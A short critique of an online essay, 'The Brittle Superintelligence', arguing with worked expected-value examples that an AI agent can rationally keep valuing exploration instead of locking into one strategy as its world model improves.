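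*The Brittle Superintelligence*, an online essay, applies the idea to AI. An agent explores as long as it expects the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. As its model of the world improves, it becomes less uncertain and expects to learn less from exploring. Eventually it stops exploring and removes its backup methods, so it can't adapt when the world changes. The essay cites Kodak, which built a digital camera in 1975 but kept concentrating on film and filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

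However, an agent can put a value on exploration. Suppose exploring reduces its reward by 1 unit a year, there is a 2% chance each year that the environment changes, and being prepared would then prevent a loss of 100 units. Exploration is worth 2 units a year on average, more than the 1 unit given up, however well the agent understands current conditions.

The essay answers that nobody can assign a probability to a discovery that depends on ideas they don't yet have. It adds that an agent whose goal includes exploration will just become locked into one way of balancing exploration against everything else. But an agent can estimate how often surprises happen without knowing what the next one will be, and the essay's own list of failed companies and theories is evidence about that rate.

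Its numerical example also supports the opposite conclusion. An agent can either make 10⁵⁰ paperclips for certain or take a 0.01% chance of making 10¹⁰⁰. According to the essay, the certain option is better under any reasonable discounting. But the gamble's expected value is 10⁹⁶ paperclips, so an agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would explore.

The argument is more convincing for systems that learn only from recent results, because they may never calculate the value of exploration. But designers can still reserve some capacity for change in these systems, as in continual backpropagation.
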